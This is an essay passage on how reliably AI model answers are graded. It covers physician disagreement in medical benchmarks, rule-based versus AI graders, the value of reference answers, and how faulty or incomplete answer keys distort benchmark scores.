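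The rate at which physicians split allows a rough correction. When two physicians label the same case 0 or 1, the probability that they differ is twice the variance within the case. Halving the split rate of about 0.225 therefore gives a within-case variance of about 0.1125, or 62% of the total label variance of 0.1807. Subtracting the 2.4% for general leniency leaves about 60% for other disagreement. The other 22 points of the unexplained 81.8% reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

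Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed the splits directly and found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Percentages of variance are nearly always low for yes-or-no outcomes, because even someone who knew that a case had exactly a 30% chance of dividing two physicians could not say whether it would. The low figures therefore don't by themselves show that the criterion matters little.

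If criteria explain 3.9% of the variance, the underlying rates at which physicians disagree have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across criteria. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation below the average, and on about 31% for one a standard deviation above it. The choice of criterion therefore matters quite a lot, although most of the uncertainty about any single case remains.

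Borgohain and Mariathas deny that the yes-or-no format inflated the share of variance they left unexplained, because the unexplained variance is 0.1477 and the total for labels with this pass rate would be about 0.18. That isn't a strong defence, since any model that explains some of the variance leaves less than the total. When they instead modelled an underlying continuous tendency to disagree, the criterion's share of the variation in splits rose from 3.9% to 6.9%.

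### Does value-laden wording matter?

The study's closest test of whether the kind of question matters was based on the wording of the criteria. Three AI models classified each requirement as factual, procedural or normative, where "normative" means roughly that it calls for a value judgment. Physicians split more often on criteria with more normative content. The split rate would rise from about 19% for criteria one standard deviation below the average on this measure to about 26% for those one standard deviation above it. But a statistical model that included this measure and the lengths of the criterion and the answer explained only 1.2% of the variation.

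Criteria with more normative content tended to have more disagreement, but the correlation of 0.31 could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.073). The result isn't decisive, partly because the sorting was rough. The three AI models that sorted the requirements agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.43), and the share they called normative ranged from 71% to 91%. Sorting errors tend to hide a real relationship. There were also only 34 criteria, with few factual ones to compare with the normative ones.

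A value-laden criterion can still be a measurement question. "Recommends emergency care" reflects a view of what a good answer should do, but a grader can often check it by reading one sentence.

The subject of the conversation did not predict disagreement any better. Physicians disagreed most often on conversations about seeking missing context (30.0%) and least often on those about hedging (19.2%), although hedging seems like a matter of judgment. No two of the 26 medical specialties had reliably different rates of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from a numerical representation of each case's full text, but did no better than guessing.

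### Missing information and borderline answers

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. For 711 of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the user's message involved uncertainty, and of what kind. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which a further question could clear up. *Irreducible* uncertainty means medicine has no clear answer.

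| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds that physicians would split by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. The categories explain only 3.4% of the variation, but here too the share of variance understates the effect. If the 3,420 cases with reducible uncertainty had divided physicians as rarely as those with none, about 31% of all the splits in this group would have disappeared. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits. The comparison did not hold the criterion constant, so differences between the criteria that apply to each type of message could explain some of the gap.

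Medical ambiguity had no effect on disagreement, but this doesn't show that interpretation questions don't cause disagreement. The ambiguity was in the patient's problem, and the physicians were grading whether an answer met a criterion. If nobody knows which of two treatments is better, physicians may still find it easy to agree on whether an answer admits this. Conversely, if a user leaves out their age and medications, physicians may defensibly disagree on whether the answer should have asked for them before giving advice.

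The quality of the answer also seems to matter. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the pass rate was below half, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%. This is partly circular, because the same physicians' labels determine both the pass rate and the splits. The relationship remained in a version of the analysis that left out the label in question, but it explained only 3% of the variation. The pattern fits the example of the warning about the bakery's prices, where a criterion was a measurement question for a clear answer and an interpretation question for a vague one.

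### What two graders cannot show

Exactly two physicians graded the answer in 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so there is no majority when they disagree. Two physicians can also agree on a contested case. If half of all physicians would pass an answer and half would fail it, two chosen at random will agree half the time.

A split between two physicians also does not show that both verdicts are defensible. Suppose every HealthBench case were a measurement question and each physician independently gave the wrong grade 13% of the time. Two physicians would then split on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 22.6% of cases, almost exactly the observed rate. The observed rate is therefore compatible with the data containing no interpretation questions, although the content of the criteria makes this very unlikely.

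Error rates of this size are not unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the expected diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category. In another study they cite, pathologists who saw the same atypia case a second time repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Finance experts have also disagreed on questions written to be unambiguous, as the next section describes.

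No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement arises because the same physician might grade a case differently another time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance. They base this range on the pathology result, so it is little more than a guess about graders of chatbot answers.

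### More specific criteria in ClinConsensus

*ClinConsensus* is a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case, and many specify drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds. If specific criteria leave less room for interpretation, physicians should agree more on them than on HealthBench's 34 general ones.

Zheng and colleagues compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772, higher than for any theme in HealthBench. Both groups judged slightly more than half of the criteria to be met, so macro-F1 should be close to the raw rate of agreement. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.54, compared with about 0.36 in HealthBench.

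This is encouraging for specific criteria, but the two tests also used different physicians, languages, answers and procedures. Even with specific criteria, the groups disagreed on nearly a quarter of the decisions.

Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues found that the contested answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should avoid a drug. The cases and criteria were the same for every model, so this looks like further evidence that borderline answers cause disagreement.

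Some of the difference may also come from how the grading was organised. The second group used between 21 and 31 annotators for each of four models, and between 4 and 12 for each of the others. The four models with the larger teams had the highest agreement, and they mostly had more people checking the second group's labels too.

The AI graders' results suggest that physicians' individual verdicts contain considerable noise. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' labels, and it achieved an average macro-F1 of 0.826 against the two physician groups, higher than the groups' 0.772 against each other. This can happen if physicians share a view of most cases but depart from it independently. For example, two physicians who each depart from the shared view on 13% of decisions will agree with each other on about 77%, while a grader that always gives the shared view will match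 each of them on 87%. The untrained version of the model averaged 0.777. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759, partly because it was stricter, passing 36.9% of criteria while the physician groups passed 51.0% and 54.3%.

### One verdict on a whole piece of work

The physicians judged one criterion at a time, but in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts judged which of two whole pieces of work was better. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

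Each expert's verdict, H, is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is the average value of:

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

When two graders prefer opposite outputs, their agreement counts as 0, and when one has a preference and the other calls a tie, it counts as half. On this measure, agreement was 70.8% among experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

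Two graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time. The experts are 20.8 points above that rate and the automated grader is 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as far, so the relative gap between them is larger than it looks from the raw percentages.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. This again fits the idea that experts agree more on clear cases, although chance agreement also rises when experts reject most of a model's work.

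Missing context is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement in GDPval, because experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified. The experts considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so two of them could agree that a spreadsheet contains an error and has an excellent layout, yet disagree about which matters more. Overall verdicts don't show how much of the 29% disagreement comes from such weighing and how much from one expert missing an error.

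### How much the kind of question accounts for

If "measurement" and "interpretation" are labels for criteria, they could explain at most about 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed in the HealthBench data. That is how much the identity of the criterion explains, and the labels cannot explain more because two criteria with the same label can still differ. Value-laden wording, an imperfect substitute for such labels, explained about 1%. Physicians would have disagreed on nearly a fifth of cases even for the criteria with the least value-laden wording.

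The limit doesn't apply to labels for individual items, which the definitions here use, because a label for a whole criterion averages over clear and vague answers. The kind of item could therefore explain much more than 7%. The evidence on borderline answers suggests this, but nobody has measured it in these data. Someone would have to review the cases where the physicians disagreed and establish whether either had made a mistake.

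## What does a single authoritative reference do for a grader?

When two physicians disagree, a reviewer can't tell which one made a mistake without something to check their verdicts against. The two-track rule for measurement questions is based on the assumption that one authoritative reference is enough. How much the reference helps depends on how the grader compares answers with it and whether the grader could have judged the answers without it.

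### Checking an answer against a key

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the model's final answer with the key character by character. If the key for the bakery's notice period is "60 days", the program accepts "60 days" and rejects "sixty days".

Rule-based checkers tolerate some differences in how an answer is written. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four of them on mathematical answers. One first checks for an exact match. If there is none, it compares the answers as numbers and accepts a difference of up to 0.01%. If that fails too, it uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal, as x(x + 1) and x² + x are.

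Such rules are easy to get wrong. Xin rewrote 4,990 known answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two of the checkers often rejected a right answer just because it ended with a full stop or a line break. The three-step checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a difference of 0.01%, so when the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

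Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on models' answers to maths problems. When these checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of the correct answers. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. *TinyV* (2025) reports that a difference as small as "∞" in the model's answer and "+∞" in the key can cause a rejection.

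An AI grader can handle such variations because it compares meanings. Under the typical instructions in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grader should accept an answer only if its final result means the same as the reference, and should ignore the reasoning behind it and any outside knowledge. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared the two approaches on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a model trained for the task accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, so these figures probably overstate how many correct answers the rules missed.

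Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that rules which match answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, while AI graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the rules first and used an AI grader only on the answers that the rules rejected. This recovered about 3 percentage points of the correct answers, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

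### Comparing instead of solving

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe precisely how a key changes the grader's task. Let R be the model's response to a question Q, and let A be the set of all correct answers to Q. Without a key, the grader must decide whether R belongs to that set:

R ∈ A

With a key a, the grader only has to decide whether R means the same as a in the context of the question:

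R ≡ a

Deciding whether *R* belongs to *A* can take as much knowledge as solving the problem, but comparing *R* with *a* mostly takes careful reading. A question in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. What is the effect on her accounts for 2023?

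A grader without the key has to know that the accounting standard permits a simplified treatment for low-value assets, under which the cost is spread evenly. The $21,000 total then comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of that, so she must also record the other $4,875 as owed. A grader with the key can look for the $7,875 and the $4,875.

Chandak and colleagues measured how much an answer key helps models grade maths problems, using Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a key and 0.98 with one. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key, much better than the far larger DeepSeek model without it.

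This comparison favours graders that have the key, because the grades taken as correct also came from comparing answers with the key, even on general-knowledge and science questions, where people did the grading. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reproduce key-based grading almost perfectly, which is useful only if the key is right.

References also helped AI graders in other tests. In *VerifyBench* (2025), removing the reference reduced AI graders' accuracy by roughly 5% to 18%, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 90.0% to 74.0%. In *SciEx* (2024), a test on science exams, AI graders generally agreed more closely with expert examiners when given reference answers.

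Comparing an answer with the one in the key isn't always the better way to grade it. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a closed loop, a grader can look for a loop. Checking whether the network has the same structure as the one in the key can be much harder, and it would mark other correct networks wrong. This is still a measurement question, because each answer has one right grade, but the best reference is a test for the required property rather than an example. For the same reason, developers often grade computer programs by running them.

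Chandak and colleagues analyzed only questions that two people judged specific enough to have a unique answer. This removed more than half of the questions they had taken from two multiple-choice tests. Many factual questions evidently need rewriting, or a list of acceptable answers, before a grader can mark responses against one key.

### When the grader cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues studied how graders perform without a key and with keys of different quality. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions like the one about the telephones, with worked answers, and each took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test and corrected the answer key for them. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators labelled each of the 1,200 answers "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure". For the finance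 questions, the annotators were the same professionals.

The annotators of the finance answers could see the worked answers and had to reject a response if any part of it was wrong. Even so, across both sets, all three annotators gave the same label, "Correct" or "Incorrect", to only 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped another 14% as ambiguous because the annotators either reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. If every answer had one right label and the annotators erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 19% of the time to produce so little unanimity.

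A key therefore doesn't remove all disagreement, even on questions written to be unambiguous. For example, someone still has to decide whether a correct figure with a loosely worded explanation counts as partly wrong. The results for AI graders cover only the clearer 86% of the answers.

Five of the models then acted as graders. In one task they judged single answers. In the other they chose between two answers to the same question, one the annotators had accepted and one they had rejected. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels, split by whether GPT-4o itself had answered the question correctly.

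| Reference given to GPT-4o | Pairs, questions it got right | Pairs, questions it got wrong | Single answers, questions it got right | Single answers, questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o graded pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Ignoring ties, a kappa of 0.16 means choosing the right answer in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With a human-written reference, kappa on the questions it couldn't answer rose to 0.83, which means choosing the right answer in more than 90% of pairs.

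Using GPT-4o's own wrong answer as the reference may have been worse than using no reference, although the margins of error overlap. This is plausible because a grader that compares answers with a mistaken reference will favour those that contain the same mistake.

Comparisons between columns need care because kappa depends on the proportion of correct answers, and models often get the same questions wrong. This may explain why GPT-4o's kappa for single answers with a human-written reference was higher on the questions it had got wrong. Within a column, the graded answers are the same, and graders always did best with the human-written reference. That reference also improved the overall agreement of all five graders in both tasks. With it, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o without one.

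The reference's correctness mattered much more than whether a person had written it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's human-verified answers, and 0.46 when given no reference. A developer could therefore save effort by having experts check a model's answers instead of writing their own.

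With deliberately wrong references, kappa was 0.21. A grader who followed a wrong reference perfectly would reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, and have a kappa close to zero. These graders scored somewhat higher because they sometimes missed that an answer contradicted the reference, and occasionally recognised that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

### Do newer graders still need the key?

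The graders in *No Free Labels* date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can answer more of its questions, so they should need a reference less often. But the models they grade have also improved, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *Variation in Verification*, in which a grader without a reference caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

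Newer models also seem better at following the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones. A grader following the new key should accept an answer that matches it and reject the originally correct one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

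GPT-4o's result is what one would expect from a grader that rejected every answer, since half of the answers matched the new key. Lee and colleagues found that, across the graders they tested, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the new key, but barely fell when the replacement agreed with the grader's prior beliefs. So these graders could compare answers with a key, but their prior beliefs overrode it when the two conflicted. This helps when the key is wrong, but it also gives the key less authority over the grade than a developer might assume.

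*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides more recent evidence on what the key contributes. The graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations first answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each configuration then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades in total.

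With full rubrics, the choice of grading model hardly affected the scores. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance, and which model graded it explained 0.2%. Larger models from the same two families gave much the same scores.

Lin then had the six configurations grade 12 of the questions again with parts of the rubric missing:

| What the graders had | ICC | Rise in scores, as a share of full marks |
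|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer, without criteria or point levels | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, but removing the official answer as well made the graders much less consistent and raised their scores by nearly two points on a 25-point question.

The damage from removing the key again depended on whether the graders could work out the answer themselves. They could on the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, and there their scores separated the six sets of answers as well as before. On questions they could check only against the key, the spread between the six sets' scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Reasoning effort had made almost no difference when the graders had the key, but it mattered without it. GPT-5.6 Luna's grades then differed from the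 full-rubric consensus by 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

No human marker graded these answers, so the ICC shows only that the AI graders were consistent with one another. With full rubrics, they gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average. This rules out gross errors but shows little about how well they graded partly correct answers, where comparison with human markers would be most useful.

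The finding about criteria also rests on few questions. Three of the 12 were writing tasks with no official answer, so at most nine could show how an answer key affects grading when the criteria are removed. The graders gave the six essays on each writing task almost the same score whatever guidance they had. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart, so the experiment can't show whether criteria help with grading essays.

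### When the reference is one good answer among many

For some open-ended tasks, nobody has a suitable reference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) left one dataset out of its reference-based tests for this reason. For many other tasks, a developer can give the grader a model answer, meaning one example of a good response. The grader must then decide how far a response can differ from it and still be good.

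In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reference answers can help graders. They had 11 models choose the better of two responses to tasks that included conversation and summarisation, and measured how often the models agreed with human annotators. Agreement rose from 72.3% with a standard prompt to 79.1% with a reference answer from GPT-4o and instructions for using it. Better instructions account for part of this gain, since agreement was 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference. Adding GPT-4o's answers to an older prompt, with little guidance on their use, gave only 74.0%.

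Stronger graders gained less from a reference. GPT-4o scored 86.8% without one and 87.6% with one it had written itself, and on summaries it did very slightly worse with one. References that people had corrected were more useful. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, GPT-4.1 scored 85.3% without a reference, 86.7% with one written by GPT-4o and 88.6% with a corrected one.

Some of the improvement probably came from measurement questions within these open-ended tasks. Under the prompt, graders had to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to check whether a response had met all the requirements. A reference answer can help with both checks without settling any matter of judgment.

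But the same prompt included an instruction to discourage content that went beyond the reference. If the reference answer was that the bakery should sign the contract, a grader following this instruction would mark down an answer that advised negotiating the price clause first.

Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that made similarity to the reference the main test. The 11 weaker graders scored 77.7% with it, still better than without a reference. GPT-4o did worse, at 84.6% compared with 86.8%. Similarity to one good answer seems to help a weak grader, but it can distract a strong one from better evidence.

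The graders also agreed with one another more often when they had the reference, 81.4% of the time compared with 76.6%. This would be encouraging on a measurement question, but on an interpretation question it may only mean that they all leaned towards the same example. One remedy is to use several references. On four of the datasets, grading each pair with references from different models and taking a majority vote raised accuracy only slightly, from 78.2% to 78.9%.

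These accuracy figures don't measure how often a reference led a grader to reject a defensible alternative, because the tests count only the human annotators' choice as right. Until someone measures this, it seems safer to give graders the source material for the facts and tell them that different advice isn't a fault in itself.

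## What happens when the authoritative reference is wrong or incomplete?

A grader who checks answers against a key will usually repeat the key's mistakes, as Krumdick and colleagues found when they deliberately gave AI graders wrong references. A key can contain a wrong answer, leave out other correct answers, or be out of date.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, had a wrong answer key for a question about the angles between stars. The question asks for one value of 1 − cos θ divided by another, and the key gave −√2. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever wrote the key had the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, and that the correct answer is 2 − √2. A quick check would have exposed the error, because 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative either.

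The answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was incomplete for a logic question. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) report in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that the key counted (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect. With or without the brackets, the formula means that F and L are true and C is false, so a model that chose the second option would get no mark for a correct answer.

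A correct key can also become wrong later. If the bakery and its supplier changed the notice period to 90 days, a key of "60 days" would be out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found a real case in EVOUNA, a collection of AI answers to general-knowledge questions. The reference answers to one question were out of date, so an AI grader that relied on them gave a correct answer a score of 0. A grader that also had facts from Wikipedia gave the same answer almost exactly 1, the highest score.

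### What faulty keys do to a score

Suppose a fraction e of a test's keys are wrong, and a model with true accuracy a never matches a wrong key. The model can only earn marks on the remaining questions, so its score is:

a(1 − e)

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. The share of its apparent mistakes that are really mistakes in the key is e / (1 − a(1 − e)), which grows quickly as models improve:

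| True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong keys | Apparent mistakes caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

In practice, models sometimes do match a wrong key. They may guess the wrong option on a multiple-choice question, make the same mistake as the key's author, or have seen the test during training. If a model matches a fraction m of the wrong keys, its score is:

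a(1 − e) + me

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% that matches half of those wrong answers scores 90.5%, while a perfect model that matches none of them scores 90%. A difference of a point or two near the top of the scale may therefore reflect errors in the key more than differences between the models. The same calculation works for incomplete keys, but the match rate on the affected items is usually higher because a model may happen to give the answer that the key lists.

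### How common are faulty keys?

In a 2024 audit, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts recorded whether each question was clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the questions they checked, and the researchers used these results to estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test are faulty.

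In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions but tied for first on the sound ones. Only three percentage points separated first place from 16th in the original ranking, so the change is less dramatic than it seems. The model scored 57% on the full set and 93% on the sound questions, so it must have matched the answer key on about 30% of the faulty ones. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and some of the faulty questions were merely unclear and had correct keys.

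HLE is newer and harder than MMLU, and experts reviewed its questions, but audits have found more faults in it. The way its developers selected questions probably contributed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, explains that the developers generally accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. But when the key is wrong, even an easy question looks hard, because correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. All 50 faulty questions pass this filter, along with only 190 sound ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers would then have to catch the errors, but the developers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

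The developers later recruited students from top US universities to solve samples of 200 questions. After two rounds of checks and corrections, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the answer keys. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading based on published literature.

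When the developers had several reviewers check biology, chemistry and health questions, they estimated the error rate at 18%. It would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to reject a key. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the key with evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Reviewers can therefore be wrong about a key too, and the estimated error rate depends on how many reviewers there are and how they settle disagreements.

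*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole test, approving 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and labelling 689 uncertain. Some of the revisions only changed the worked solution, which doesn't affect grading. We can use GPT-5.2's scores to estimate how many text questions had changes to their wording or answer. Its score rose by 38.0 percentage points on those questions and by 9.95 points on all text questions. If its score on the other text questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of all text questions.

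Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions, then had physics PhD students review the 98 it never got right. The reviewers blamed the question or the answer key in 86 cases, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in only 8. Those 86 are 43% of the 202 questions, and the share of faulty questions could be higher because nobody checked the ones the model got right.

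Without the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing any 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise 47.3% to about 82%, so the corrected score is only as reliable as the reviewers' verdicts. The reviewers had seen a preliminary review by an AI, which may have influenced them. Two reviewers checked 84 of the questions and disagreed about the cause of the failure on 24, including 13 where one blamed the model and the other blamed the question or key. A third review settled these cases.

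Faulty answer keys don't always change which model looks best. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical exam questions, most of which had divided the leading models or been missed by all twelve models tested. It objected to 136 keys, and a second reviewer told to defend the keys agreed with 125 of the objections. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except that two models tied at 86.83% ended up 0.31 points apart.

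The same audit suggests a way to find suspect keys. On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The audit upheld objections to 59 of these keys. Such agreement is therefore a good reason to check a key, but it doesn't justify replacing it unchecked. The auditors were also AI models, so they could have shared some of the twelve models' mistakes.

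### When the experts had made the mistake

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of them. When the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that all but one of these apparent failures came from subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Three uncorrected answer keys would have lowered that score from 98% to 92%.

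An automated analysis also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept every convention the models had used. This was fair to those models, but a future model could still lose a mark by using another valid convention.

Checking only the rejected answers has a similar weakness, because a wrong key that a model happens to match will go unnoticed. This is unlikely with numerical answers that are hard to guess, but much more likely with multiple-choice questions, where a model can match a wrong key by chance.

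### When the key omits correct answers

In the general-knowledge questions that Feng and colleagues studied, the references were more often incomplete than wrong. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers in EVOUNA, and a third resolved their disagreements. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct were incorrect.

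AI graders that had only the references tended to repeat these errors. On 26 correct answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA, their average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders that also had retrieved facts averaged between 0.65 and 0.78.

Adding more graders with the same incomplete references would not help, because averaging doesn't remove an error they share. Even a very large panel would score these correct answers at only about 0.3.

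Removing the references causes the opposite problem. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), cited by Feng and colleagues, found that AI graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed a grader, FactForm, that uses references and independent facts in a fixed order. A language model first searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence the evidence. It then writes a short factual note. If the answer matches a reference, it normally gets full marks. If it doesn't, the grader checks it against the note, and may use its own knowledge if the note isn't enough to judge the answer. The grader also reduces the score for any serious factual error.

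FactForm's average error, giving correct and incorrect answers equal weight, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders. The improvement came from answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA. On answers marked correct, a simple AI grader with only the references did better, with an error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244. When the references are complete and up to date, it is hard to do better than comparing answers with them, and retrieved facts can introduce errors. A loosely worded note can make a wrong answer look right, and a current Wikipedia article may not describe the period the question is about.

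### Repairing keys takes several people

The simplest precaution is to find errors before anyone uses the answer key. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants had to write a full solution to every question they contributed, even though graders would never use it. Writing the solution was enough to expose a mistake in several cases. Participants could also read one another's questions and solutions, which led them to correct further errors, some of them major. After the workshop, the authors rechecked any question that no model had solved.

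A second expert can also solve the problem without seeing the key. Ansari and colleagues had to do this for CritPt, a test of research-level physics, because its official solutions are secret. Their physicists worked out answers to 56 of its 70 problems. Graded against these answers, with the problems' original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6%, although its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, it would have scored about 66% on the full test. The official keys or the official grader must therefore have rejected many answers that the physicists accepted, and outsiders can't tell which was wrong while the keys remain secret. But only one physicist solved each problem, so some of the new keys could be wrong too.

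A test needs a way for people to appeal errors that survive until publication. HLE's developers invited the public to report errors, checked every report themselves, and consulted the question's author where appropriate. Someone should also be able to defend the answer key during an appeal, because objections can be wrong too. In the medical audit, the second reviewer rejected 11 of the 136 objections.

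Corrected answer keys need version numbers, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. The same GPT-5.2 model scored 33.4% on the original HLE text questions and 43.3% on the revised ones. HLE's developers have announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. Deciding what to change in a key usually requires several raters.

Most of these remedies bring several raters back into measurement questions, where the two-track rule seemed to need only one reference. But agreement among raters doesn't make a grade right. If ten physicists had approved −√2, one student who pointed out that the ratio can't be negative should have overruled them all. The rule makes more sense if it requires a single reference when answers are graded, and several people to establish that reference and correct it later. If they can't agree on the facts, as with the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues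 labelled uncertain, it is better to leave the question out of the score than to choose the reference answer by vote.

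## Can a rubric turn a matter of judgment into a matter of fact?

A developer can leave a factual question out of the score if experts can't agree on the answer. The safety of medical advice is harder to leave out, since it may be the main thing the developer wants to know. Developers usually write a rubric that divides the judgment into criteria, each closer to a yes-or-no check. If this worked perfectly, interpretation questions would become measurement questions, and nobody would need several raters to agree.

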